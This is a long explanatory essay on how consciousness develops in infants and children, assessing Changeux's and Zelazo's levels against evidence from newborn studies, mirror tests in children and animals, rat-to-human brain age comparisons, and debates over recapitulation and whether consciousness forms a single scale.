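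This is also a cluster argument, but it relies on what younger infants lack. By Frohlich and Bayne's rule, these absences are only weak evidence that younger infants aren't conscious. A stroke can take away a person's speech but leave their experience, and Henry Molaison was conscious although he formed hardly any new memories of events. The same abilities could therefore be good evidence that a 15-month-old is conscious, even though their absence reveals almost nothing about whether a six-month-old is.

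The argument from higher-order thought is harder to dismiss. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a pain is conscious only if the person has the thought that they are in pain. Newborns seem unable to think about their own mental states, so if he is right, their brains would register an injury and they would cry, but they would feel nothing. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts a conclusion of this kind. He says it seems so implausible because when we imagine a baby's pain, we imagine a pain that we are aware of, and wrongly assume that the baby's is the same. This explains how our intuition that babies feel pain could be mistaken, but doesn't show that it is.

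Passos-Ferreira first replies that a higher-order theory need not require so much. Rocco Gennaro, who defends such a theory, thinks infants have rudimentary concepts of themselves and of some mental states, enough for very simple higher-order thoughts. Uriah Kriegel thinks a conscious state represents itself, and that this need not involve concepts. Infants could be conscious on either version, but nobody has shown that newborns have even simple awareness of their own states.

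She also argues that the demanding versions are implausible because adults often have sensory experiences without thinking about them. Someone absorbed in a film does not seem to keep thinking that they are seeing it. Rosenthal would answer that the higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, so we should not expect to notice them. That answer is consistent, but it makes his theory hard to test in babies, since one could credit them with unnoticed thoughts too.

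Her third argument is that experience could begin long before the frontal cortex matures if it depends mainly on the back of the cortex, as Koch and others propose. Connections between neurons are densest at about three months in the sensory areas, but only at about 15 months in the frontal cortex, close to Perner and Dienes's date. Researchers still disagree about whether experience in adults depends mainly on the front or the back of the cortex, so this argument shows only that an early onset is possible.

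Passos-Ferreira's case for consciousness in newborns rests partly on flexible behaviour, which the philosopher Michael Tye uses as a sign of consciousness. Newborns change how they suck when their milk is too warm, for instance, and may refuse it. This is weak evidence on its own, because a nematode also changes its response to danger when it is hungry. The case is stronger when brain responses and anatomy also suggest consciousness.

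By five months, different kinds of evidence agree well enough to make the late-onset view unlikely, unless one already accepts a demanding higher-order theory. The case for experience at birth is weaker because it rests on one small study of tone patterns, on brain networks that are still poorly organised, and on behaviour that might not require experience.

### A newborn and the five clauses

We can judge whether a newborn meets Changeux's lowest level of consciousness by what it can do, without settling what it feels. Psychologists have found ingenious ways to test the abilities of babies a few days old.

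Newborns move without prompting, and some of their movements look purposeful. In 1995 Audrey van der Meer, Ruud van der Weel and David Lee attached small weights to newborns' wrists, which tended to pull the arm down. The babies resisted the pull when they could see the arm, either directly or on a video screen, but not when it was out of sight.

The best evidence of representation comes from a test of touch and vision. In 2003 Arlette Streri and Edouard Gentaz placed a small cylinder or prism in newborns' right hands, out of their sight. When the babies then saw both shapes, they looked longer at the one they had not held. Something in the baby must have stood for the shape itself and not just for the feeling in the hand. This requires more than the loose sense of "representation" does, but less than a mouse's use of a remembered place.

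Long-term memory can be shown in newborns by testing whether they remember what they heard in the womb. In 1986 Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked women to read a story aloud twice a day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies could hear that story or a new one by changing the rhythm of their sucking on a dummy. They more often sucked in the rhythm that produced the familiar story, even when a woman other than their mother read it. They had remembered it for at least a couple of days.

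The same method shows that memory guides what newborns approach. In 1980 DeCasper and William Fifer found that newborns change their sucking to hear their mother's voice instead of a stranger's. The voice was not playing when the baby began to suck, so the baby was not simply turning towards a sound. Newborns also approach a familiar smell. When offered both of their mother's breasts, most chose the one that researchers had moistened with amniotic fluid, whose smell they knew from the womb.

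It is uncertain whether newborns meet the strict version of this clause. Nobody has adapted the devaluation test used on mice to newborns, by making a familiar voice less attractive and then checking whether the baby stops sucking to hear it. The sucking could therefore be a new habit that a pleasant sound has strengthened. Evidence about avoidance is weaker, because withdrawing from a needle is a reflex and an unpleasant smell is present when the baby turns away.

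Exploration is the hardest clause of the criterion to assess in newborns because they cannot lift their heads or move around. Lagercrantz and Changeux write that the first arousal drives the newborn to explore, particularly to look for its mother's breast. But a baby may follow a smell to reach its source without gathering information. Eye movements are better evidence of exploration. Awake newborns scan their surroundings even in darkness. They also look less at a picture as it becomes familiar and then longer at a new one, so what they have already seen affects what they look at next.

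| Clause | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous movement | Yes | Yes |
| Forming representations | Yes | Probably |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Probably, for sounds |
| Approach and avoidance from memory | Yes, for approach | Not shown |
| Exploration | Yes, with the eyes | Not shown |

A full-term newborn therefore meets the criterion much better than an infant of 26 weeks, and Lagercrantz and Changeux's 2009 description of its state as "basic or minimal consciousness" fits their own criterion reasonably well. The newborn also meets it better than the nematode, mainly because its representations seem richer. But there is a stronger case that a fruit fly meets the last two clauses, since it can search for a place it remembers. The newborn's most impressive memory, of its mother's voice, comes close to meeting three clauses by itself, because the baby formed it in the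 womb, kept it through birth and now acts to hear the voice again. No experiment has yet shown a newborn using that memory to explore.

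## How the higher levels are said to develop

Zelazo explains every level above minimal consciousness by one operation, which he calls reflection. The brain takes something the child is already conscious of, feeds it back and processes it again along with other information. Each further pass puts it in a wider context, and the child becomes conscious of it at a higher level.

### From seeing a ball to sorting balls

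Marcovitch and Zelazo (2009), in *A hierarchical competing systems model of the emergence and early development*, describe the first pass in detail. In their model, when a minimally conscious baby sees a ball, the sight calls up a rough description from memory, which immediately sets off the action the baby most strongly associates with it, such as reaching. If the brain reprocesses the description first, it can match the description to a label, such as the word "ball". The child can then keep the label in working memory and use it as a goal, even when the ball has rolled behind a chair or another toy is closer.

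A one-year-old may use a label without being aware of using it. Marcovitch and Zelazo think this awareness takes another pass, and they treat many two-year-olds' readiness to name familiar objects as evidence of it. The ball example comes from *Self-Reflection and the Cognitive Control of Behavior* (Marcovitch, Jacques and colleagues, 2008), where the child goes on to think about how this ball relates to one it lost yesterday. Zelazo's research on rules suggests how the example would continue.

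| Level | Age in Zelazo's model | What the child can do with the ball | Most complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Birth | See it and respond to it | None |
| Recursive consciousness | End of the first year | Match it to a label and keep looking for it when it is out of sight | None, but the child can pursue a remembered goal |
| Self-consciousness | End of the second year | Name it and be aware of the name | One rule, such as "red ones go here" |
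| Reflective consciousness, first grade | About three | Sort it by colour or by shape, but not switch between the two | A pair of rules: "red ones here, blue ones there" |
| Reflective consciousness, second grade | About four | Treat it as a red thing in one game and a round thing in another | A higher rule that selects the right pair |

More passes allow more complex rules because a child must notice that it knows two rules before it can choose between them. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood*, illustrate this with someone who needs to post a letter. The simple rule is to post it on seeing a mailbox. A more complex rule is to follow the simple one only before five o'clock and to go to the post office after that. To follow the complex rule, the person has to consider the simple one and ask whether it applies.

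### Searching in a second place

In Jean Piaget's A-not-B task, an adult hides a toy several times at one place, A, and then hides it at another, B, while the infant watches. Nine-month-olds often search at A again, an error that 12-month-olds usually avoid, so Marcovitch and Zelazo credit only the older infants with recursive consciousness.

The younger infants seem to have a representation of where the toy is, but not to use it to control their hands. Some look at B while reaching for A. In a 1998 experiment by Ahmed and Ruffman, infants who made the error still looked longer, as if surprised, when an adult pulled the toy out of A.

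Marcovitch and Zelazo predicted that practice at A would first increase the error and then reduce it. Practice strengthens the habit of searching at A, but only up to a limit. Each search also gives the infant another chance to reflect, and they assume that an infant who has reflected once in the task will keep doing so. After *n* hidings at A, they set the strength of this habit at 0.49 + log₃₃ *n*, with a maximum of 1. The chance of reflecting is 4.6% each time, so the chance of not having reflected yet is 0.954ⁿ. Multiplying these two values gives the chance of searching at A when the toy is at B.

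| Hidings at A | Errors the formula predicts | Errors by nine-month-olds | Errors by two-year-olds in a harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 43% | 29% |
| 6 | 75% | 79% | 63% |
| 11 | 60% | 57% | 39% |

The formula has three adjustable numbers and only three results to match in the nine-month-olds, so its fit there is weak evidence. The same rise and fall in two-year-olds is better evidence, since rival theories do not predict that extra practice will ever reduce the error. In a third experiment, two-year-olds dug for objects in a sandbox. Their searches took longest after 11 hidings at A and were much quicker after 15. The theory therefore predicts a peak, but not how many hidings it takes to reach it.

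The formula does not require the reflection to be conscious. In 1989 Dehaene and Changeux had already simulated the task with a small neural network. With direct connections from input to output, the network behaved like an infant of seven and a half to nine months. When they added units for memory and for rules, it performed like a 12-month-old, so the improvement need not involve any new experience.

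Some animals also do well at remembering where something is. In 1917 the psychologist Walter Hunter reported that his daughter, then 13 to 16 months old, searched for an object in one of three boxes after a delay. She did better than a rat in a similar test, but worse than a raccoon and a dog. Remembering a hiding place is therefore weak evidence for a level that Changeux illustrates with monkeys and possibly some birds.

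### Pointing and sharing attention

Pointing gives more support to Zelazo's date for the start of recursive consciousness. In a 1998 study, Malinda Carpenter, Katherine Nagell and Michael Tomasello followed 24 infants from 9 to 15 months of age. Most infants first shared attention with an adult, then followed the adult's gaze or pointing, and then began to direct the adult's attention, typically at around a year.

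In 2004 Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues tested what 12-month-olds want when they point at something interesting, such as a puppet. An adult responded by looking only at the puppet, looking only at the baby, ignoring both, or looking back and forth between them with interest. The babies seemed satisfied only by the last response, and otherwise tended to repeat the gesture. They apparently wanted to share their interest, which is what Changeux's recursive level requires. But a baby might share interest in the puppet without labelling it, so the result supports Zelazo's timing more than his mechanism.

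### Recognising oneself in a mirror

To test mirror recognition, an experimenter secretly marks a child's face and then shows the child a mirror. A child who reaches for the mark on its own face has linked the reflection to its body. According to Rochat, infants begin to do this at about 18 months. In Beulah Amsterdam's original 1972 study, 65% of children aged 20 to 24 months recognised themselves.

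Older children can still be confused by images of themselves. Rochat describes a three-year-old called Jennifer who saw herself on television with a sticker on her head. She named herself and the sticker, then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" Children aged three and younger reach for a sticker on their own head when they see it in live video, but not when they see it in a recording made three minutes earlier. Until they are four, most children do not answer "me" when asked who is on the screen.

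Failing the mirror test does not show that a child lacks self-consciousness. In 2011 Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues gave it to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years, and only two touched or removed the mark. Many of the others froze and stared at the mirror. It is implausible that nearly all these children, some of them old enough for school, lacked explicit self-awareness. They may have been unfamiliar with mirrors, or unsure whether they were allowed to remove a mark an adult had put on them.

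### Switching rules and understanding false beliefs

Zelazo's main test for the reflective levels uses cards showing, for example, red rabbits and blue boats. A child first sorts them by either colour or shape, and then has to sort the same cards by the other. Most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds keep using the first rule, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules on every trial and the children can say, for instance, where the rabbits should go in the shape game. By five, children typically switch without trouble. Zelazo and colleagues date the higher rule needed for switching to about age four, which is an average for a gradual change.

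A similar gap between knowing rules and using them appears at a younger age, with a single pair of rules. In a 1991 experiment, Zelazo and Reznick asked children to sort pictures by whether the things shown are found inside or outside a house. Three-year-olds sorted them well. Children two to five months younger could say whether a telephone, for example, belonged inside, but they failed to use the rules to sort the pictures.

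The failure to switch has several other explanations. Zelazo and colleagues found that young children usually manage four rules that do not conflict, so an inability to remember four rules at once seems unlikely to be the cause. Children may be unable to stop attending to the old feature. Morton and Munakata simulated the task in 2002 with a network that had to keep the new rule active against a bias built up by the old one. When they strengthened the connections that sustain activity, the network remembered the current rule better and went from failing to passing, without reflecting on either rule.

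False-belief tasks are the usual test of theory of mind. In one version, a child watches a character put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Someone moves the chocolate to a drawer, and an experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Younger children tend to say the drawer. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julianne Watson combined 178 studies and found that about 20% of answers were correct at two and a half years, rising to 50% at about three years and eight months.

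Children who do well at card sorting also tend to understand false beliefs. This fits Zelazo's theory, because a child who knows where the chocolate is must set that knowledge aside and reason from the character's point of view. But both tests require children to suppress an obvious answer, so the correlation is weak evidence of a new level of consciousness.

The age also depends on the kind of test. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched for a toy in a place that did not match the adult's false belief. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. The infant findings may explain the early date that Changeux and his co-authors gave for theory of mind in 2020.

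### Which level a newborn has reached

Farisco and colleagues place newborns at the recursive level, while Lagercrantz and Changeux place them at the minimal level. Both groups cite Zelazo, but only Lagercrantz and Changeux follow his model. Marcovitch and colleagues, including Zelazo, write that the roots of reflection are present "at least by the end of the 1st year"; they do not claim that newborns already reflect. In 2014, Lagercrantz still called the newborn "conscious at a minimal level".

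Changeux could still place newborns at the recursive level by his own criteria, without following Zelazo. But newborns do not point, show social referencing or use objects for their intended function, so the case for placing them there relies mostly on how they respond to touch and whether they imitate.

The touch evidence comes from a 1997 experiment by Rochat and Susan Hespos. Touching a newborn's cheek usually makes the baby turn towards the touch with an open mouth, a response called rooting. Rochat and Hespos found that 24-hour-old babies rooted more when an experimenter touched their cheek than when their own hand happened to touch it. Lagercrantz and Changeux overstate this result when they write that newborns do not respond to their own touch.

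Rochat attributes the difference to "double touch". When a baby touches its own face, it feels both the hand touching and the face being touched, while an experimenter's finger produces only the second sensation. A baby could respond to this difference without relating one representation to another. Even crickets distinguish the effects of their own actions from outside events, because a signal from the neurons that drive their song dampens their hearing with each chirp. Jablonka and Ginsburg include this ability among the features of minimal consciousness, so having it does not show that a newborn has gone beyond that level.

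Lagercrantz and Changeux also mention that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. This shows that newborns can tell the two sounds apart, perhaps because one is more familiar, but they could do so without knowing whose cry it is.

Imitation would be stronger evidence, because a baby copying an adult who puts out their tongue has to match a face it can see to a movement of its own that it can only feel. Barresi and Moore's intermediate levels require a similar combination of information about self and other. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied several gestures, including opening the mouth and putting out the tongue. Changeux relied on this work in his lecture.

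The largest attempt to replicate newborn imitation, published in 2016 by Janine Oostenbroek, Virginia Slaughter and colleagues, found no reliable imitation of anything. The team tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks with 11 models, including facial expressions, hand gestures and sounds. The infants put out their tongues about as often after some of the other models as after seeing a tongue. Earlier experiments by Susan Jones had suggested why smaller studies might find an effect. Young babies also put out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music, so the movement may be a sign of interest.

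Meltzoff and several colleagues replied that the 2016 study used unsuitable methods and that its data did contain evidence of tongue imitation. The original team disagreed. In 2021 some of its members combined 336 results from many experiments and found a positive average effect. But the size of the effect depended on which researchers ran the experiments, and there were signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. Some babies may copy tongue movements under the right conditions, but the evidence is too uncertain to place all newborns at a higher level.

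An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists facial imitation and recognition of their own crying among newborns' abilities. Farisco and colleagues do not rely on imitation, so their placement of newborns at the recursive level has even less support. Newborns belong at the minimal level, both in Zelazo's model and on the evidence about what they can do.

### Rochat's layers of self-awareness

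A newborn can be at the minimal level of consciousness and still have some sense of its own body. Rochat argues that self-awareness grows in layers, like an onion, and that later layers do not replace earlier ones. He illustrates the layers by describing how a person at each level would interpret what they see in a mirror.

| Rochat's level | Age | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | Birth | The body feels different from other things |
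| Situation | About two months | The body has a place in relation to other things |
| Identification | About 18 months | The reflection is "me" |
| Permanence | About three years | The person in an old photograph or video is also "me" |
| Meta-self-awareness | Four to five years | Other people have a view of "me" |

In one experiment, two-month-olds sucked on a pacifier that produced sounds. They sucked differently depending on whether the pitch followed the pressure of their sucking or varied at random, but newborns did not. In another experiment, infants of four to six months were less willing to lean out for an object when researchers attached weights to their wrists, although they could still move their arms. They seemed to take their own balance into account.

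Rochat also cites weaker evidence, including a report that six-week-olds copy the direction in which an adult sticks out their tongue. This is doubtful if babies that age do not reliably imitate the tongue movement itself. The pacifier and reaching experiments do not depend on whether babies imitate, but a baby might pass them by adjusting its movements to the effects of those movements, without being aware of itself.

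Changeux claims that explicit self-consciousness arrives at the end of the second year. Rochat's account conflicts with this only if "self-consciousness" covers all self-awareness. Rochat also treats the first two levels as implicit and the later ones as explicit, and he places mirror recognition at about the same age. But he divides later development into three steps over several years. A two-year-old who recognises themselves in a mirror may not yet recognise themselves in the same way in a photograph from last week.

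The layers also explain why adults do not always function at the highest level. A tennis player absorbed in a match relies on the first two levels, and thinking about the shape of a backhand usually makes it worse. Someone engrossed in a film may briefly have no self-awareness. On Rochat's account, the highest level a person has reached is the most self-awareness they are capable of, and they may have less at any given moment.

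### Monkeys, birds, chimpanzees and fish

The animals in Changeux's scheme do not fit its tests very well. Vervet monkeys learn from one another. In 2013 Erica van de Waal and colleagues reported that young wild vervets ate only the colour of corn that their mothers preferred, and that males who moved to a new group usually adopted the local preference. But there is little evidence that vervets point things out merely to share interest, a central sign of the recursive level in human infants. This behaviour is rare even in wild chimpanzees. In 2022 researchers described a chimpanzee called Fiona who held out a leaf towards her mother until her mother looked at it, apparently only to show it to her.

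Some birds do better in tests of the next level, self-consciousness. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Changeux assigns memory for past episodes to self-consciousness, although he only tentatively puts birds at the recursive level. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues reported that two of five magpies tried to remove a coloured mark they could see only in a mirror, but another team failed to replicate the result in 2020.

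Chimpanzees have the strongest claim to the third level. Many but not all have passed the mark test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, while monkeys usually fail it. In 2015 a team in Shanghai trained rhesus monkeys for several weeks by shining an irritating laser at their faces in front of a mirror. Most of the trained monkeys then touched marks they could see but not feel, and used the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies. It is unclear whether the training gave these monkeys a new level of consciousness or taught them what a mirror is useful for.

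In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues tested the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. They injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats on the sand or rocks after looking in the mirror. They did not do this when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror. Critics suggested that the injection might have irritated the fish, and that four animals were too few.

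Kohda's team answered many of these objections in 2022. All 14 new fish with a brown mark scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Seeing the same mark on another fish did not make them scrape. Blue and green marks had no effect, probably because they do not look like parasites. In 2023 the team reported that fish with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not photographs of themselves. Photographs do not move, so it is harder to explain the fish's behaviour as a reaction to movements that match their own.

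If passing the mirror test is enough for self-consciousness, a wrasse is at a higher level than a vervet monkey or a one-year-old child. One could accept that ranking, but the wrasse might have only the abilities needed to connect an image with its own body. Khvatov (2026) argues for this more limited interpretation of mirror tests in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*. Animals are more likely to pass if they rely on sight, can reach the mark and care about removing it. Wrasses ignore blue and green marks, so a wrasse tested only with those colours would fail despite having the same abilities.

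Khvatov would build a profile of each species from several tests. An animal might have to judge whether its body will fit through a gap, or recognise that its own weight is holding down an object it wants to lift. Such tests can show whether an animal takes its size or weight into account before acting, but they would need to rule out habit and simple preferences, such as always choosing the larger opening. A species could do well on one test and badly on another, which would make it hard to assign it to a single level of self-consciousness.

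### New experiences or new things to think about

Zelazo and colleagues intend the levels to describe children's subjective experience as well as their behaviour. Marcovitch and colleagues suggest that each pass adds detail to the child's representation of the ball. If so, a four-year-old might experience the ball more richly than a baby does. Alternatively, the four-year-old might just know more about the ball, such as its name and which game it belongs to, without it looking any different.

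Results from adults favour the second interpretation for at least some of the tests. Marcovitch and colleagues describe a task in which people saw three items, such as a blue shoe, a red shoe and a red teapot. They first chose two that were alike in one way, then two that were alike in another. Adults who had to keep repeating the word "toyboat" did worse on the second choice but not the first. Smacking their lips, a task matched for difficulty, did not have this effect. Inner speech therefore seems to help people switch between descriptions, but repeating a word presumably doesn't make a toothache fade or the red shoe look less red.

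Zelazo could reply that these adults briefly drop to a lower level, since his theory allows a person's level to vary with what they are doing. But this drop would be a loss of reflection, and the experiment gives no reason to think that their other experiences become weaker or fewer.

If experience required thoughts about one's own mental states, as Rosenthal holds, the higher levels would matter more, because the first such thoughts would create experience where there had been none. Zelazo's model does not allow this, because it counts a newborn as conscious before any reflection. *Consciousness and control* (1999) uses children's behaviour to argue against a theory of this type by Dienes and Perner. It argues that, on their theory, 18-month-olds should already be able to represent their own attitudes explicitly, yet Dienes and Perner explain three-year-olds' failure to switch rules by saying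 that children of that age still lack this ability. A theory with several degrees of reflection avoids this inconsistency, but it still has to explain what makes the lowest degree conscious.

Some new thoughts bring new experiences. By two or three, many children look embarrassed in front of a mirror and hide their faces, which Rochat links to an awareness of how others see them. A baby who cannot imagine how another person sees it presumably cannot feel embarrassed, although it may feel frightened or uncomfortable. *Our Own Minds* (2010) describes a similar change, arguing that self-consciousness is at first mostly about how the child relates to the outside world, and only later in childhood also about the child's own mind.

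Embarrassment and pride add to what a child can feel, but they do not show that the child's pain, hunger or sight of a red ball has become more conscious than it was at six months. The tests measure memory, control, social understanding and self-recognition reasonably well, but any of these could change whether or not the rest of the child's experience does.

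## Whether evolution and childhood follow one ordering

Changeux matched rats with preterm infants, and chimpanzees with children approaching two. One ordering can describe both evolution and childhood only if children develop through stages that match a sequence of species, those species form a single line, and consciousness varies along one scale. These assumptions are separate. For instance, children could develop in a fixed order that no series of species matches.

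### A preterm infant and a newborn rat

When Lagercrantz called the brain of a 25–30-week infant "analogous (though not identical)" to that of a newborn rat or mouse, he was comparing how mature the two brains are. Researchers can check such comparisons with models that convert age in one species into age in another. They record when the same events happen in both species' brains, such as fibres first crossing between the hemispheres, and fit an equation to the dates.

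Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2017), in *A translational model to determine rodent's age from human foetal age*, did this for humans and rats with 94 events from 153 studies. They found that two groups of brain regions develop at different paces. If *h* is the number of weeks since conception in a human, and *r* the number of days since conception in a rat of the same maturity, then:

- for the cortex, cerebellum and hypothalamus, *r* = 0.774*h* + 7.417
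- for the brain stem and spinal cord, *r* = 1.258*h* + 6.832

Gestational age is about two weeks more than *h*, so *h* is 23 for an infant at 25 weeks' gestation. The first equation then gives 25.2 days after conception, which is the age of a three-day-old rat, since rats are born about 22 days after conception.

| Part of the brain | Rat matching a 25-week infant | Rat matching a 30-week infant |
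|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 3 days old | 7 days old |
| Brain stem | 14 days old | 20 days old |

According to this model, no single rat age matches the infant as a whole. Someone who thinks experience depends on the brain stem would compare the infant with a much older rat than someone who thinks it depends on the cortex. The model's predictions for rats were typically accurate to within two and a half days, but Ohmura and Kuniyoshi had few events from late pregnancy, so these figures are rough.

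Other estimates differ by weeks. *Prenatal Hypoxia–Ischemia Induces Abnormalities in CA3 Microstructure* equates a newborn rat with a human at about 30 weeks of gestation, and a seven-day-old rat with a full-term baby. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Findings of Term and Preterm Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* matches a two-day-old rat to about 22 weeks and a seven-day-old to 34. According to *Therapeutic Interventions in Rat Models of Preterm Hypoxic Ischemic Injury*, researchers long matched the seven-day-old rat to about 38 weeks, based on when brain growth peaks, until more detailed comparisons moved the match to 32–34 weeks. *Brain Maturation as a Fundamental Factor in Immune-Neurovascular Interactions in Stroke* equates the first five days after birth with 23–32 weeks, but cautions that no single day can represent the whole brain. Lagercrantz's comparison falls within this range, so it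 is reasonable as a rough statement about the cortex.

Matching infants and rats by the maturity of their cortex leaves out most of what the two animals can do. The infant's cortex may already respond to sound, while a newborn pup's ears are still closed. The rat soon overtakes the infant in movement. *Altered GABA Signaling in Early Life Epilepsies* calls the usual matching of ages "very oversimplified" and points out that week-old rats can walk away from the nest. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, describe human newborns as having advanced senses but immature movement. Most of Changeux's five clauses concern what an animal does, and an infant can do much less than a rat whose cortex is equally mature.

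The comparison also doesn't account for brain size. A human cortex contains hundreds of times as many neurons as a rat's, and most of them exist well before full term. *Translating time* (Charvet, de Sousa and Vassilopoulos, 2025) attributes the large number in primates partly to a longer period of neuron production.

A more serious problem is that we do not know whether the pup is conscious, since it lacks the adult abilities on Changeux's list. So even if the two brains matched exactly, we still would not know whether the infant is conscious.

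### Recapitulation

The idea that individual development repeats evolution is much older than the four-level scheme. In 1866 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel argued that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in order. He took the folds in a human embryo's throat, for example, as a trace of a fish-like ancestor. In the early twentieth century the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall extended the idea to childhood and adolescence. He thought children's games repeated the activities of earlier humans.

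Karl Ernst von Baer had given a better description of embryos in 1828, when he held that the embryos of different species start out alike and grow apart. A human embryo therefore resembles a fish embryo but never an adult fish. The folds in an embryo's throat help form gills in fish, but in humans they form parts of the jaw, ear and throat. Biologists eventually abandoned Haeckel's version. Evolution can speed up one developmental process and delay another, and these changes in timing, called heterochrony, disrupt any neat replay of ancestral stages.

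Modern comparisons of brain development support von Baer. Cusack and colleagues describe a model that predicts the dates of 271 events in 18 mammals, and its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the observed dates (*r* = 0.993). The events happen in much the same order in every species, but birth falls at very different points in the sequence. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, humans are born slightly less mature than macaques and much more mature than rats and mice. Charvet and colleagues find that human newborns are about as mature as newborn great apes.

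The shared sequence describes development within each species. No stage of childhood corresponds to an adult mouse, whose brain has completed events that take a child years. The species' relative rates of development also change after birth. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi cite a comparison of the visual cortex in which human development after birth was about seven times slower, relative to the rat's, than their own equations imply for the fetus. An age conversion that works before birth would therefore be badly wrong for a toddler.

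Changeux combines both kinds of comparison. At the lowest level he compares immature humans with immature rodents, as von Baer would have. At higher levels he compares children's abilities with those of adult monkeys and chimpanzees, which is closer to Haeckel. He does not claim that children pass through the minds of their ancestors, so he needs another reason to expect the two sequences to match, such as that some abilities are impossible without others.

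In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that experience and unlimited associative learning appeared together in evolution. But they think that in a child, experience comes first, because a baby inherits a nervous system that evolution has already shaped for feeling.

### Why living species do not form a line

Even if children passed through a fixed series of stages, Changeux would still need a series of animals to compare them with. In the 1960s many psychologists thought they had one. M. E. Bitterman, for example, gave similar learning problems to fish, turtles, pigeons and rats and classified each result as fish-like or rat-like. Turtles learned spatial problems as rats did but visual problems as fish did, and Bitterman described the pattern as a progression up a scale.

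In a 1969 paper, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this practice and blamed it for the lack of theory in comparative psychology. They pointed out that fish, turtles, pigeons and rats are all living animals and none is the ancestor of another, so differences between them do not show the order in which abilities evolved. Dewey (2007) explains the mistake with the example of a rat, a cat, a monkey and a human lined up in a row. The row suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, but no cat descended from a rat, and each species has its own way of thinking.

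Long before evolutionary theory, ancient and medieval writers ranked all beings on a *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. According to Marino (2024), Jean-Baptiste Lamarck applied the ladder to nervous systems, which he thought became more perfect and gained new mental capacities higher up the ladder. After Darwin, the ladder survived as the "phylogenetic scale". Marino writes that this scale seems scientifically legitimate because it appears to reflect descent. Darwin himself had sketched an evolutionary tree in 1837, according to *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (2008).

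Changeux's rats, vervet monkeys, chimpanzees and humans are ordered by how closely they are related to us, but they are not successive stages of one lineage. The last common ancestor of rats and humans, which probably lived more than 70 million years ago, was neither a rat nor a primate, and rats have been evolving ever since. The lineage of birds separated from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago, so a magpie is as closely related to a rat as to a chimpanzee. If some birds have recursive consciousness, their lineage did not reach it by passing through a rat's stage and then an ape's.

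Biologists reconstruct ancestors by comparing branches of the evolutionary tree. If rats, monkeys and humans all have an ability, their common ancestor probably had it too. If only some birds and some primates have it, it more likely evolved twice. Scrub jays remember what they hid, where and when, and this ability may have evolved separately from similar memory in primates. Ranking living species by ability doesn't show whether they inherited an ability from a common ancestor or evolved it independently.

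Even the lowest level may not correspond to a single step in evolution. Irwin (2024), in *Growing Confidence and Remaining Uncertainty About Animal Consciousness*, considers it highly likely that consciousness arose several times, in animals with very different brains, and then diverged. Flies and mice could then have become minimally conscious separately, just as flies and bats evolved wings separately. Grouping them at one level would describe a similarity between them rather than a step that their common ancestor took.

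Irwin does not rule out a single early origin of consciousness, followed by loss in some lineages. In that case a simple living animal might be simpler than its ancestors, and its position at the bottom would again reveal little about evolutionary history. Some animals also become simpler as they grow up. A sea squirt larva swims with the help of a small brain, then attaches itself to a surface and loses much of its nervous system, so it moves down a scale of abilities during its life.

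A supporter of ranking can drop the claim about ancestry. The psychologist Gary Greenberg defended comparative psychology against Hodos and Campbell by arguing that evolution does produce improvement, measured by complexity. He recommended a modified ladder based on T. C. Schneirla's idea of "integrative levels". One can rank living animals by complexity, just as one can by weight, without implying that any descended from another. But such a ranking no longer shows the order in which kinds of consciousness evolved, which Changeux's scheme was partly meant to show. It also requires a single measure that applies to all the animals.

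### One scale of consciousness

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that no such measure exists even for the conscious states of a single person. Doctors often speak of "levels" of consciousness when they compare wakefulness, drowsiness, sedation, dreaming and the states that follow brain injury. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen objected that a creature cannot have a subjective point of view to a greater or lesser degree, and that these states differ in several ways at once, so nobody can put them in a single order.

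A vivid dream and light sedation illustrate the second objection. A dreamer may experience a detailed scene but cannot use it to answer a question or pick up a glass. A lightly sedated person may be able to do both, but notice less and think slowly. The dreamer might have the richer experience and the sedated person more control, so neither ranks higher overall. The three proposed describing such states along several dimensions, including which contents can enter consciousness and what the person can do with them.

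Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) quotes Hohwy as saying that a person is "always either conscious or not conscious". How much the person is conscious of varies, as does what they do with it. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a patient with brain damage can recognise a relative's voice than how conscious the patient is.

The argument was about temporary states, whereas Changeux's levels describe what a species or a child of a certain age can normally do. A sedated adult still has language and memories and can use them again when the sedative wears off, but a mouse has no language to recover. The dimensions that separate sedation from dreaming may therefore be the wrong ones for separating a mouse from a monkey. The argument's logic still applies, because ranking two animals that are each ahead in a different respect requires a reason to give one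 respect more weight.

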